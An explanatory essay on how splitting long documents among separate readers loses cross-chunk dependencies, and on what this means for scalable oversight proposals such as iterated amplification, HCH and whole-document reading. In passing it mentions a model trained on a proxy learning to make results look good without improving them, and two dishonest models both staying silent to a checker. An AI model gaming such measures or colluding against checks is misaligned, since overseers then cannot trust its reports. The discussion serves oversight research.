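# Dependencies between distant parts of a long document that no single part reveals

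## What cannot be seen in any one piece of a long document

Some documents are too long for any one reader. A person may lack the time, and a language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. A common solution is to cut the document into pieces, give each piece to a separate reader, and combine their reports. This works for many questions, such as whether a contract mentions a certain company, because each reader can check for the name without seeing the other pieces. It can fail when the answer depends on several pieces together, such as whether page 3 conflicts with page 90, or whether a dozen small oddities amount to fraud.

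A *chunk* is one contiguous piece of the long document. A *chunk reader* is a person or model that sees only one chunk. Each chunk reader writes a *bounded summary*, which has a fixed maximum length no matter how much the chunk contains. The *combiner*, also a person or model, sees only these summaries and produces the final answer. If there are too many summaries for one combiner, several combiners can each condense a group of them and pass the results to another combiner. This structure is a *decomposition tree*, in which a task splits into subtasks, these split again, and the answers pass back up. A *cross-chunk dependency* is a fact about the document that depends on two or more chunks together and cannot be determined from any one of them.

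Context windows have grown a great deal. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) summarized novels with models that took in 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most of the models that Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* took in 128,000. People still split documents, partly because models tend to get less accurate well before the window is full.

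### Five kinds of dependency

Here is an invented report about one night at a vaccine depot, in four chunks. Real chunks would run to many pages.

1. On the evening of 4 May the depot held 1,000 boxes of vaccine in three cold rooms, and no box came or went before morning. The backup generator had passed a test at the depot on 2 May. Painters had pushed a steel cabinet against the back wall of the corridor. The temperature log for the night has no crossings-out.
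2. Ms Lind ran the evening shift and handed over to Ms Okafor at ten. All 400 boxes in Room A spoiled. The log has a reading for every hour, exactly on the hour.
3. At half past ten she noticed a warning light and decided not to call the engineer. All 350 boxes in Room B spoiled. In the morning a cleaner found the depot's only thermometer with a flat battery.
4. The 300 boxes in Room C survived. The generator stood in a repair shop in another town from 28 April to 9 May. The cooling failed because something had blocked the air vent in the back wall of the corridor. On 6 May the night technician asked the office for a blank log sheet.

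The simplest dependency is a reference whose meaning is given in another part of the document. The "she" in chunk 3 is presumably Ms Okafor, but her name and the time of the handover appear only in chunk 2. Someone who reads only chunk 3 can report that a woman ignored a warning light, or guess the missing details.

Two passages can also contradict each other when neither looks odd alone. For example, one might say that a generator passed a test at the depot on 2 May, and the other that it had been in another town since 28 April. Anyone who sees both passages will notice the problem at once, so the only difficulty is getting them to the same reader.

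The box numbers are also inconsistent, but only when all four are considered together. The three rooms add up to 400 + 350 + 300 = 1,050 boxes, but the depot held 1,000. Any three of these figures can be true together, so a checker who compared every pair of chunks would miss this inconsistency.

Each oddity in the temperature log has a possible innocent explanation. A tidy technician may leave no corrections, and a punctual one may take readings exactly on the hour. Batteries go flat, and offices run out of forms. Taken together, these facts suggest that somebody wrote the log after the event. A sum can settle the question about the boxes, but here a reader has to judge how much each hint is worth and whether the hints are really separate. Anthropic described a practical case on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025. A user who asks the company's model Claude to click a button on a website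 may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and one click doesn't reveal which. In ordinary prose, too, a judgment may be clear only from the whole passage. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), a report by the research organization Ought on an experiment with film reviews, describes a paragraph that as a whole was favourable to a film, although hardly any single sentence in it conveyed a verdict.

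The last case is a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. The steel cabinet, which is just furniture in chunk 1, turns out after chunk 4 to be the likely cause of the whole loss. Someone summarizing chunk 1 alone could reasonably leave the cabinet out, because nothing they had read showed that it mattered.

The technical literature usually uses broader categories. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "inter-chunk dependency", where pieces of evidence in different chunks rely on each other, from "inter-chunk conflict", where they contradict each other, and *SPD-RAG* (2026) repeats this distinction. Five kinds are more useful here because they need different remedies. For example, a list of who was on duty would resolve the reference in chunk 3 but would not help with the cabinet. Such problems also arise in practice. In OpenAI's book-summary project, Wu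 and colleagues encountered misread references, early details that mattered only later, and hints too slight to appear in any chapter summary.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to reason that since no chunk reader can see the problem, splitting the document must lose it. That runs together three separate questions:

- Is the property visible in one chunk?
- Can a combiner recover it from bounded summaries if the readers know what to report?
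- Can a combiner recover it if the readers do not know the question in advance?

None of the five dependencies in the depot report is visible in any one chunk. But if the combiner tells the readers beforehand that it will check the box count, each can send back a single figure, only a few characters long, and the combiner can add up the rooms and find the discrepancy. The generator dependency is no harder to find if the instruction is to report every date and place connected with the generator. Even the cabinet dependency can be found, provided the reader of chunk 1 knows to look for an explanation of a blocked vent in the corridor's back wall.

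A reader that knows the question may still not know what to report from its chunk. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the second smallest number in a long list. If one chunk contains 1, 8 and 9 and another contains 2, 6 and 7, readers who apply the question only to their own chunk return 8 and 6, and the right answer, 2, is lost. In Xu and colleagues' system, a separate model called the planner rewrites the instruction so that every reader returns its two smallest numbers. The answer still depends on both chunks, but the combiner now receives 1, 8, 2 and 6 and can answer correctly.

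Matters are worse when nobody knows the question yet. Allow the reader of chunk 1 twenty words. They might go on the number of boxes, or the generator test, or the state of the log, and the painters' cabinet would be a strange choice. A real chunk holds hundreds of such facts, and whichever ones the reader keeps, some later question will need one of the others. (How much a short summary can preserve in principle is a mathematical matter with fairly sharp answers, which come later.)

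Experiments on splitting documents differ in whether the model reading each chunk knows the question. Zhou and colleagues give every chunk reader the user's question along with the chunk. Wu and colleagues had their model summarize books without a question, then tested whether another model could answer questions from the summaries. A good score when the reader has the question is weak evidence of how well it would do without one.

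Someone overseeing a long piece of work usually wants to know whether anything is wrong with it. Every chunk reader can be asked this, but it gives the reader of chunk 1 no reason to mention a cabinet. The question falls between having no question and asking for box numbers, but in practice it is closer to having no question.

Xu and colleagues offer a way to separate the loss that comes from splitting from ordinary mistakes. They write the quality of a split system, relative to a perfect answer, as a product of three ratios:

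quality of the system = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity

Task fidelity is the score of an ideal team divided by the score of the correct answer. In the ideal team, every chunk reader writes the best report the format allows, and the best available combiner puts the reports together. Aggregator fidelity measures how far the actual combiner falls short of the ideal one on the same perfect reports, and model fidelity measures how much the actual readers' errors lower the score further. If the three ratios were 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the system would score about 0.49, and flawless readers with a flawless combiner would raise that only to 0.6. Task fidelity depends on the document, the question and the report format together. For example, the box count cannot be recovered from reports limited to one sentence on the main event, but reports that give the number of boxes preserve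 everything needed for it.

### Why AI safety researchers care

*Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check directly. The original worry was that AI would produce work beyond human understanding. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume is likely to overwhelm human reviewers long before that, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A reviewer might understand any page of that output but be unable to read all of it. The same difficulty arises outside software. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written group statement meant to summarize 1,000 people's opinions. It is already hard to check whether the model made up some of those opinions, and the paper suggests,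 among other remedies, breaking the check into smaller tasks.

The best-known proposal of this sort is *iterated amplification*. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes it as a way to train a model on questions too hard for its human teacher. The person breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the model, and composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to predict the whole team's answer. This makes it a slightly better assistant, which improves the team, and the process repeats with the model training on the improved team's answers. The model answers at random at first, so the person does all the work, but if all goes well it eventually approximates an enormous team of copies of the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering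 questions with access to a model M, and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. The person never reads the whole document but may look at small parts as needed, and they hope the question will break down until each remaining piece depends on "only isolated facts". The depot's cabinet is an isolated fact, but somebody in the team still has to think of asking about it. The published experiments don't help much here, since they used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in the person's place. Christiano and colleagues say these results don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. They also note that the tree exists only during training, and that the finished model may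 learn to treat a problem as a whole. That helps somewhat, but the answers it learns to predict still come from the team and reflect the team's blind spots.

Alignment researchers call the idealized limit of this process *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to a perfect imitation of themselves, which can consult another imitation, and so on without end. Each one answers easy questions directly and splits up hard ones, so the work eventually finishes. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a target for real systems to approximate. Much of the debate about it is over whether any number of people with a day each can work out what one person learns over years.

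*Factored cognition* is the broader idea of solving a task with many workers who each see little context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question, but can delegate to 100 fast copies of yourself, each also limited to 15 minutes of thinking. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, there are 10,100 helpers, none of whom needs to understand the whole task. Ought's later primer says this is attractive for safety because explicit reasoning steps are easier to supervise than a single opaque result.

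All of this assumes that the parts can be put back together. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt this for the case that matters most to them, judging that a new AI system is safe. Suppose ten research papers each provide evidence that the system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own, and all ten rest on the same untested assumption. Someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, although no individual paper contains an error. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal such dependencies, because three or more papers can depend on one another even when no two do. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols have no good way to recombine such evidence.

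So far the protocols are mostly proposals. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier AI lab using one in production. Splitting itself is closer to practice. Anthropic developed a monitoring system that summarizes individual interactions with its model and then summarizes the summaries, because some harms show up only across many interactions.

Researchers disagree about how to handle cross-chunk dependencies, and there are broadly four approaches. The first is to keep combining separate judgments, but to focus on telling the reader of chunk 1 what to look for. The second is to give the whole report to a *whole-document reader*, a person or model that takes in the entire text at once and so sees both the cabinet and the vent. The third is to have readers work in sequence and pass along *running notes*, a text of limited length that each reader updates for the next, in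 the hope that the cabinet is still in the notes at chunk 4. The fourth is *re-reading*, in which someone who learns about the vent in chunk 4 goes back to the original text of chunk 1 and looks for whatever stood against the wall.

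## The case for judging pieces separately and combining the results

Paul Christiano, the researchers at Ought and OpenAI's alignment team made the fullest case for judging pieces separately, mostly between 2018 and 2022. They accepted that splitting the work has costs, but started from the premise that nobody judges it properly as a whole either.

Christiano and colleagues take the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. An AI trained to copy people's verdicts would be no better than those verdicts, and one trained on how the designs turned out would need ten years for each new data point. Developers often use something they can measure sooner, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system trained hard on that measure may learn to make results look good without improving them. Another option is to split the question. One assistant can look up what comparable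 projects cost, another can work out which passengers each design serves badly, and a person can then weigh the answers. Weighing them requires value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and the hope is that the model learns these from the person along with everything else.

A team of model copies doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies do 10% better together than one copy alone, that is enough to train a slightly better model and repeat the process. The copies can work one after another, and they avoid the internal politics of a human team. Learning to split a problem may also be easier than learning to solve it directly. In the group's puzzle experiments, a model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of single steps in splitting a problem.

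Splitting also leaves a record that people can follow. OpenAI published some of its book summaries with all the intermediate steps, and the newsletter Dynamically Typed gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet*. The play shrinks from 25,433 words to 5,809 (72 summaries of sections), then to 692 (seven summaries of those summaries), then to 116. Anyone who doubts a plot point in the final summary can trace it back through the earlier summaries to Shakespeare's text. If they know which detail to look for, they can also find the level at which it dropped out.

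Splitting also doesn't rule out questions about how the pieces fit together. In a post on iterated amplification, OpenAI describes a person who splits the job of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two kinds of attack might interact. The third task is there only to catch what the first two would miss, although whoever does it depends on what the others thought worth reporting. OpenAI also assumes that a person can do very small instances of the job, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious, but no single line in the depot's temperature log is suspicious.

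### The factored cognition hypothesis

Informally, the *factored cognition hypothesis* is that people can perform any task by repeatedly splitting it until each piece is small enough for one person to do. Wu and colleagues, who built the book-summary system, call it an open question how far this holds for natural tasks.

One argument for judging pieces separately and combining the results comes from computing. Any algorithm is a series of small steps, so a large enough team of people passing short messages can carry it out. If the team fails at a task, it is because nobody on the team worked out which steps to take.

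A second argument relies on the size of the imaginary team. Each round of iterated amplification adds roughly one level to it. If everyone has two assistants, a hundred levels contain about 10³⁰ people, and a team that large can use very inefficient methods. A report of 3,000 sentences contains about 4.5 million pairs of sentences and 4.5 billion groups of three, and the team could check every one for a conflict. It could even check every group of ten. It would find both the contradiction about the generator and the mismatch in the box numbers, even if nobody had suspected them. Nobody would ever run such a team. A model would have to learn to predict its answers with far less computation, and whether that is possible for a given task is a separate question.

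A formal version of the hypothesis shows where dependencies between chunks appear. An *explanation* of a claim *s* is a list containing subclaims *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and the statement "*s*₁ to *s*ₙ together imply *s*." Anyone who rejects *s* must reject at least one item on the list. Each item can have its own explanation, which produces a tree. Each statement *s* also has a difficulty *d*(*s*), which is how hard a particular person would find it to verify. The hypothesis is that, for every question, the correct answer has a tree in which that person can verify every statement at the bottom.

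The depot's box numbers fit this well. Four subclaims each report a figure from one chunk, and the fifth statement is that these figures cannot all be right. Checking it takes some addition and no access to the report. The temperature log is harder. Each of the four hints takes one glance to confirm, so nearly all the difficulty moves into the statement that together they imply a forged log. Somebody could split that again, into whether the hints are independent and how often an honest technician leaves no corrections. The hypothesis requires this to end in easy statements eventually, and nobody has shown that it always does. (Ought tested people's judgments of single steps in arguments about film reviews, an experiment that belongs with the later discussion of evidence.)

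A good tree may exist without anyone being able to find it. This matters less for *debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. A debater who already knows the answer supplies the explanation, the opponent picks the item that looks weakest, and the judge checks only that statement. In HCH, the endless chain of people consulting copies of themselves, the people also have to find the explanation. Suppose a question has a million possible explanations, only one of them easy, and a person has time to try a hundred at random. Their chance of finding the easy one is one in 10,000. The spoiled vaccine is a similar case, because the explanation is very easy once someone has put "a cabinet stood against the back wall" next to "something blocked the vent in the back wall".

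Assistants can help look for good questions, but people also ask better questions as they understand a problem better, and that takes many rounds. If each answer increased a person's understanding by 10%, then 20 answers, which someone might get through in 15 minutes, would increase it about sevenfold, and 100 answers nearly 14,000-fold. The growth rate is invented, but if anything like it holds, adding more assistants with 15 minutes each does not replace one person who keeps going. The best reply is that a team large enough to try everything doesn't need good questions.

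### OpenAI's book summaries

OpenAI tried the idea on whole novels. Its *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) calls the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. The team chose narrative fiction because they thought it was the hardest kind of book to summarize.

A fixed program with no learned components cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarized these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and repeated the process on the results, usually through four levels in all. An average book produced about 200 passages at the bottom level and 20 summaries at the next. Each step was generally meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. The model read the book's original text only at the bottom level.

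Later passages are hard to understand without the beginning, so Wu and colleagues also gave the model its earlier summaries from the same level, as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, for example, the model's input also included the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The pieces are therefore not handled entirely separately, and the method partly resembles keeping running notes. The earlier summaries would help with the "she" in chunk 3 of the depot report if the summary of chunk 2 mentioned the handover, but they would not help with the cabinet, because the added context comes only from earlier passages.

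To train the model, OpenAI first paid people, called *labelers*, to write example summaries, which the model learned to imitate (*behavioral cloning*). The labelers then compared pairs of the model's summaries and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and *reinforcement learning* adjusted the summarizer to produce summaries that the second model scored highly. Comparing was about three times as fast as writing.

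For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. OpenAI said a 6 was about average for a human-written summary. Most of the model's summaries were clearly worse, and many read like lists of events. The model did much better on nonfiction than on novels, and five of the six nonfiction books ranked in the top seven.

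One result favours the splitting view. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the model only on the *first subtree*, the opening 10 to 13 passages of a book and the summary that combines them. On whole books, it did about as well as versions trained on all parts of the tree. So human supervision covered only roughly the first 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of each book, and the model handled the rest without it.

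The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, though full-tree training should have helped. Wu and colleagues could not work out why. They suspected too little tuning and poor sampling of tasks, among other things, and could not rule out a bug. They also noticed that labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This is a problem for any decomposition tree, because the people judging the upper levels depend on the quality of the output of the lower levels.

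Wu and colleagues also used the summaries to answer questions from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. A question-answering model scored 18.5 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers when given only the final summary. It scored 21.0 when given the longer summaries from one level down, so the last round of summarizing had removed some useful details. An older system that searched the original text for relevant passages scored 32.0.

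In a small follow-up, they included the question at every step of the tree, so the model could look for relevant information in each chunk. They then checked 100 questions by hand. The resulting text correctly answered 29 of them, compared with 10 when the model had summarized without a question. Another 8 and 12, respectively, had answers that were partly correct or could be inferred. The sample was small, and many of the books in the collection turned out to be the wrong ones. Still, with the same system and the same kind of material, including the question nearly tripled the number of correct answers, though the whole tree had to be run again for each question.

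The often-quoted saving of "over 50x" compares the labeler time needed for one whole-book summary with the time needed for one small task in the tree. A labeler took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as one small task. In the time that produced up to 100,000 small examples and comparisons, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. The figure doesn't mean that splitting gave equally good summaries for a fiftieth of the labeler time, since nobody trained a model on whole books to compare.

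### Errors that a local check approves

Wu and colleagues confirm in an appendix that labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had worked from, not against the part of the book the summary covered. This rule made the work fast, but an error caused by missing context can look correct.

Wu and colleagues' own best example comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. Someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model saw only a short passage and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who saw the same passage would have little reason to object. One level up, another labeler would see a batch of summaries, one of which mentioned a proposal, and a combined summary that repeated the proposal would be accurate under the rule. Wu and colleagues do not say so, but their design implies that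 both labelers can do their jobs perfectly and still approve a false statement.

Labelers usually worked through the opening passages of a book in one go, so they remembered more of the story than the model had seen and could have caught some of these errors. The final raters had read the whole book, and they scored the finished summaries much lower than labelers had scored the individual steps at any level. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors building up from one level to the next. Part of the gap probably comes from errors that the earlier labelers could not have seen, though nobody measured how much.

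In the same appendix, the team describes a version they would have preferred, in which labelers would treat the lower-level summaries as an aid and go back to the book whenever these seemed contradictory or confusing. They decided against it because the models' context windows were too short and it would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work. This version might still have missed the proposal, since a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel wouldn't seem contradictory or confusing.

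Training, like checking, treated each small task separately, and no reward passed from one part of the tree to another. A summary of chapter 1 earned no extra reward for keeping a detail that turned out to be crucial in chapter 30. It might have scored lower, because the guidelines told labelers to penalize small details that seemed unimportant. A model trained this way on depot reports would learn to leave out the cabinet.

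Wu and colleagues raise this problem, with the example of a clue in a mystery novel whose importance only emerges later. Their labelers also reported that the model often confused characters and credited people with things others had done, a fault at or near the top of their list. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. Splitting the text did not cause all of these errors, since GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards. It took later studies with better controls to separate the two causes.

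They propose replacing the fixed program with a *learned decomposition*, in which the model itself decides what to ask. In their sketch of how this might work, the model asks for one subtask at a time, so that each request can depend on the answers so far. This would be a real improvement. A reader who met an unknown character in chapter 2 could ask who she was, and someone who had read chapter 1 would answer. After learning about the blocked vent in chunk 4, the system could ask what stood against the corridor's back wall. (At that point it is going back to the original text, so the first approach has turned into something close to re-reading.)

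Wu and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. They describe a novel in which a main theme, such as love or resentment between characters, builds up through many details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Unlike the vent, which naturally leads to a question about the wall, no single detail here gives anyone a reason to ask. A supporter of splitting could reply that every chunk reader should get a standing list of things to report, including signs of how the characters feel about each other. That would work for themes somebody had thought to list, but each added item would make the reports longer.

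### From 2022 to 2026

A year after the book project, the OpenAI team was still mainly pursuing model-assisted evaluation. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) lists the book summaries as its first example. Another example is a model that wrote criticisms of its own answers, which helped people find 50% more flaws on average. OpenAI also warned that this kind of help could amplify subtle biases in the assistant. Unlike a model that reads one chunk of a book, the critic sees the whole answer, so the team's idea of assistance already included more than splitting up the text.

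By 2022 Ought was calling systems built on factored cognition "process-based", in contrast to "outcome-based" systems, which developers train on final results alone. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) provided some support for the claim about traceability. It compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning by language models with methods that break a question into subquestions. The decomposition methods performed well, and their reasoning was a more faithful account of why the model gave its answer. Because the questions tested reasoning, the result is little evidence about facts spread over a long document.

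By 2026 engineers routinely split long texts, but using splitting to help people supervise work they cannot check was still mostly a proposal. One of the original reasons for splitting, that books did not fit in a model's context window, has also weakened. The average book in OpenAI's project was about 200 passages of 600 tokens, or 120,000 tokens, which fits in the 128,000-token windows that were common by 2025. A model can now process many such novels whole, but a person checking its summary against the book still has to read for 12 hours.

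## The case for having one reader take in the whole document

The most direct remedy for a cross-chunk dependency is to leave the document in one piece. Someone who reads the whole depot report sees the cabinet mentioned on one page and the blocked vent on another, and may connect them even though nobody asked about either. Supporters of this approach think better instructions to readers of single chunks recover only part of what splitting the document loses.

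The rest of a document can change what a passage means. Suppose page 12 of a loan agreement requires the borrower to repay everything within 30 days of a default, and a definition on page 140 says that a late interest payment is not a default. If separate readers summarize these pages, an accurate summary of page 12 will still mislead whoever combines the summaries about what happens if the borrower pays interest late. They can correct this only if the reader of page 140 chose to report the definition.

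A better split would have kept those two pages together, but whoever made it would have had to know that they were connected. People often know this about familiar kinds of documents. Lawyers expect definitions to alter clauses, and auditors expect invoices to match deliveries. With an unfamiliar document, finding the connections may be most of the work. In a discussion of factored cognition, an engineer who had worked on complex devices said that the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was sometimes to realize that the team had misunderstood what users needed. Teams of ten managed this because everyone kept explaining things to everyone else, until they all understood much of the whole. The engineer expected a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail completely.

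Chunk readers could ask for the context they lack, but only if they notice a gap. In the depot report, the reader of chunk 3 would easily notice that "she" is unexplained, but the sentence about the cabinet in chunk 1 is complete on its own, so its reader would have no reason to ask about it.

### Wentworth's critique of problem factorization

In 2022, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, attacked the idea of splitting up intellectual work. He called his piece an uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He was writing about problems in general, and he thought copies of himself would do fine in small teams that worked together in person, so he was not recommending a single reader. But his reasons for doubting that people can divide a problem well apply to documents too.

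Wentworth calls HCH, the imagined chain of people consulting copies of themselves, "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Its defenders say that real bureaucracies fail because of office politics, which helpful copies would not have. Wentworth answers that most bureaucrats are decent people who try to help, and their organizations work badly anyway. He thinks they lack good *interfaces*, meaning places to divide a problem so that the people on each side need to know little about the other side's work. Production lines and competitive markets show that some good interfaces exist. An alignment strategy based on splitting problems needs them almost everywhere, because it splits every subproblem again, and a single subproblem that people cannot split may ruin the result.

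Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law, drawing up a contract together. He expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract alone. He had seen the same with product designers and programmers. Companies would pay well for a general solution to this problem, and he takes the lack of one as strong evidence that it is hard.

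Wentworth also doubts that the person at the top can judge the answers. Telling an expert from an impressive fake takes some knowledge of the subject, and someone without that knowledge will also struggle to choose a judge. The person could begin by asking the team which questions to ask, but Wentworth asks where that would end, since the helpers would first need to work out what to ask their own helpers. Nobody could see from the finished list that an important question was missing. He concedes that the same is true of a person's own thinking. Someone reading the whole document can overlook the cabinet too, but they don't have to rely on anyone asking for it.

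The computer scientist Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth far too confident. His first objection was that copies of one person share the same values. Economists explain most of the inefficiency in organizations by the different interests of the people in them. Removing those differences from economists' models eliminates most of the difficulty of working together and makes it hard to explain why large firms exist at all. Wentworth replied that people with a common goal still have to find out how much their choices burden one another. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, but spent hours each week negotiating rules until they agreed that everyone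 would simply pay the house for the infection risk they took.

Wei Dai's second objection was that labour in the tree is free. Finding out how much something burdens another person may be slow, detailed work, but that hardly matters to a team of unlimited size. He asked why shared values and unlimited free labour would still not be enough. Wentworth's answers are only partly convincing. He said that if organizations needed only more coordinators, they would already spend much more of their budgets on them, and that in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow. But he admitted that good coordinators are expensive and that managers may avoid hiring rivals, and neither problem would limit a team of copies. His point about the person at the top is stronger than his reply about budgets, because adding helpers does not show people which question they forgot to ask.

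Wentworth also argued that a large tree selects for persuasive messages, whether or not they are true, even if nobody intends it to. Somebody far down the tree ignores their task and instead sends up an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is gripping, the next person passes it on. A huge tree produces many such messages and filters them at every level, so the ones that reach the top are the most persuasive of an enormous number.

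Some invented numbers show when this selection would matter. Suppose one in a thousand reports at the bottom is gripping but false, and each combiner reads ten reports and passes on the most gripping. After one level, about 1% of the surviving reports are of this kind, after two levels about 10%, after three 63%, and after four nearly all. If every combiner discarded nine in ten of them, the share would stay at about one in a thousand. The result therefore depends heavily on how well people in the middle of the tree can recognize a bad argument while seeing little of its context. One defender of HCH accepted that this kind of selection might become a major problem, but saw no good evidence from real organizations that it makes teams useless. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the team could run experiments to test its claims.

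With long documents, the same pressure would also remove dull facts. A report that Ms Okafor ignored a warning light will be chosen over a report about painters and a cabinet at every level, even though both are true.

### Ought's programming relay

Wentworth's main experimental evidence was a trial that Ought ran from September to November 2018. Programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematical insight and working code. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The relay ended when a programmer reached the right answer, which the website could confirm.

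The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four. On one of the four, players built quickly on what others had left them. Another attempt missed the correct answer by 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

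Wentworth regards the trial as a plain failure of the kind any company would predict. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone. The trial had no control group, and the project's leader said it was unclear whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. A defender of factored cognition had predicted the poor result before the trial, including that a player would ignore everyone else's notes, and said he would have expected much more from 30-minute turns.

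The totals somewhat support Wentworth. The players put in 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Ought estimated that one of them working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. But the time was spread unevenly, and 15 of the 40 problems never had more than five players. The trial is also only indirect evidence about long documents, because every player could read the whole puzzle but lacked the time to absorb it along with other people's notes. The relay was therefore closer to passing on running notes than to combining separate reports.

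### What a large context window allows

Engineers have a more practical argument, that models can now read the whole document. A language model relates words to one another through *attention*. As it processes each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. It repeats this in many layers. When it reaches the word "vent" in chunk 4, it can draw directly on the word "cabinet" in chunk 1, however many pages lie between them, without a chunk reader having to decide beforehand that the cabinet was worth mentioning.

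Letting every token attend to every other takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 128,000 tokens to a million makes the text about eight times as long and the number of pairs about 61 times as large. Designers therefore limit how many pairs a model has to process. *Gemma 4*, a primer on Google's model of that name, describes how the model alternates between two kinds of layer. In local layers, each token can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance, so the computation grows in proportion to the text's length. In global layers, it can attend to the whole text, and the last layer is always global. A token can still attend to a distant passage in such a model, but only in the global layers.

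Context windows of about a million tokens were common by late 2026. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all four of the company's latest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have one, while the older Claude Opus 4 had a window of 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up at most 922,000. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists up to a million, and Google's *Long context* lists a million or more for many Gemini models. Google counts 100 tokens as roughly 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens is roughly 600,000 to 800,000 words, more than *War and Peace* contains.

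The advice to developers has changed accordingly. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes older ways of coping with a small window, such as replacing earlier text with a summary or searching a database for relevant passages. Some of these remain useful, but the guide now recommends starting by putting everything into the window. Doing so is also fairly cheap. OpenAI charges $18 for GPT-6 Astra to take in 900,000 tokens, including the doubled rate for inputs above 272,000 tokens.

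A model's accuracy tends to fall as a text gets longer, even when the text fits in the context window, and the model can pass only a limited amount of information between distant parts of the text. Some material doesn't fit at all, such as everything a large company's AI systems write in a month.

### Checking a reader who has read everything

The main objection to using whole-document readers for oversight is that people who cannot read the document cannot easily tell whether the model read it well, or honestly. Suppose a model reads a 900,000-token report on the safety of a new AI system and says it found no problems. OpenAI's labelers took over 12 hours for a book of about 120,000 tokens. At that pace, a person would need about 90 hours to check the model's verdict by reading the report. A decomposition tree at least leaves intermediate summaries for people to inspect.

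Wentworth's contract example also applies here. The model has read the document, the overseer knows what matters to them, and they communicate through a short report that summarizes the entire document. The overseer may therefore never learn about the cabinet, even though the model has read about it.

The model can often make its findings easy to check by citing passages. In the generator case, the overseer needs to read only two sentences. They should also read a little around each passage and ask about definitions, because of cases like the loan agreement. Citations help less with the temperature log, where the hard part is weighing the hints together. When the model reports that nothing is wrong, it has no passage to cite.

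A second model that reads the whole document can help with that case. Developers could reward it for finding what the first one missed, much as in debate. If it points to the passages about the cabinet and the vent, the overseer only has to check those two passages. If it reports nothing, that is weaker evidence, because two models with similar training may overlook the same things, and two dishonest models might both keep quiet.

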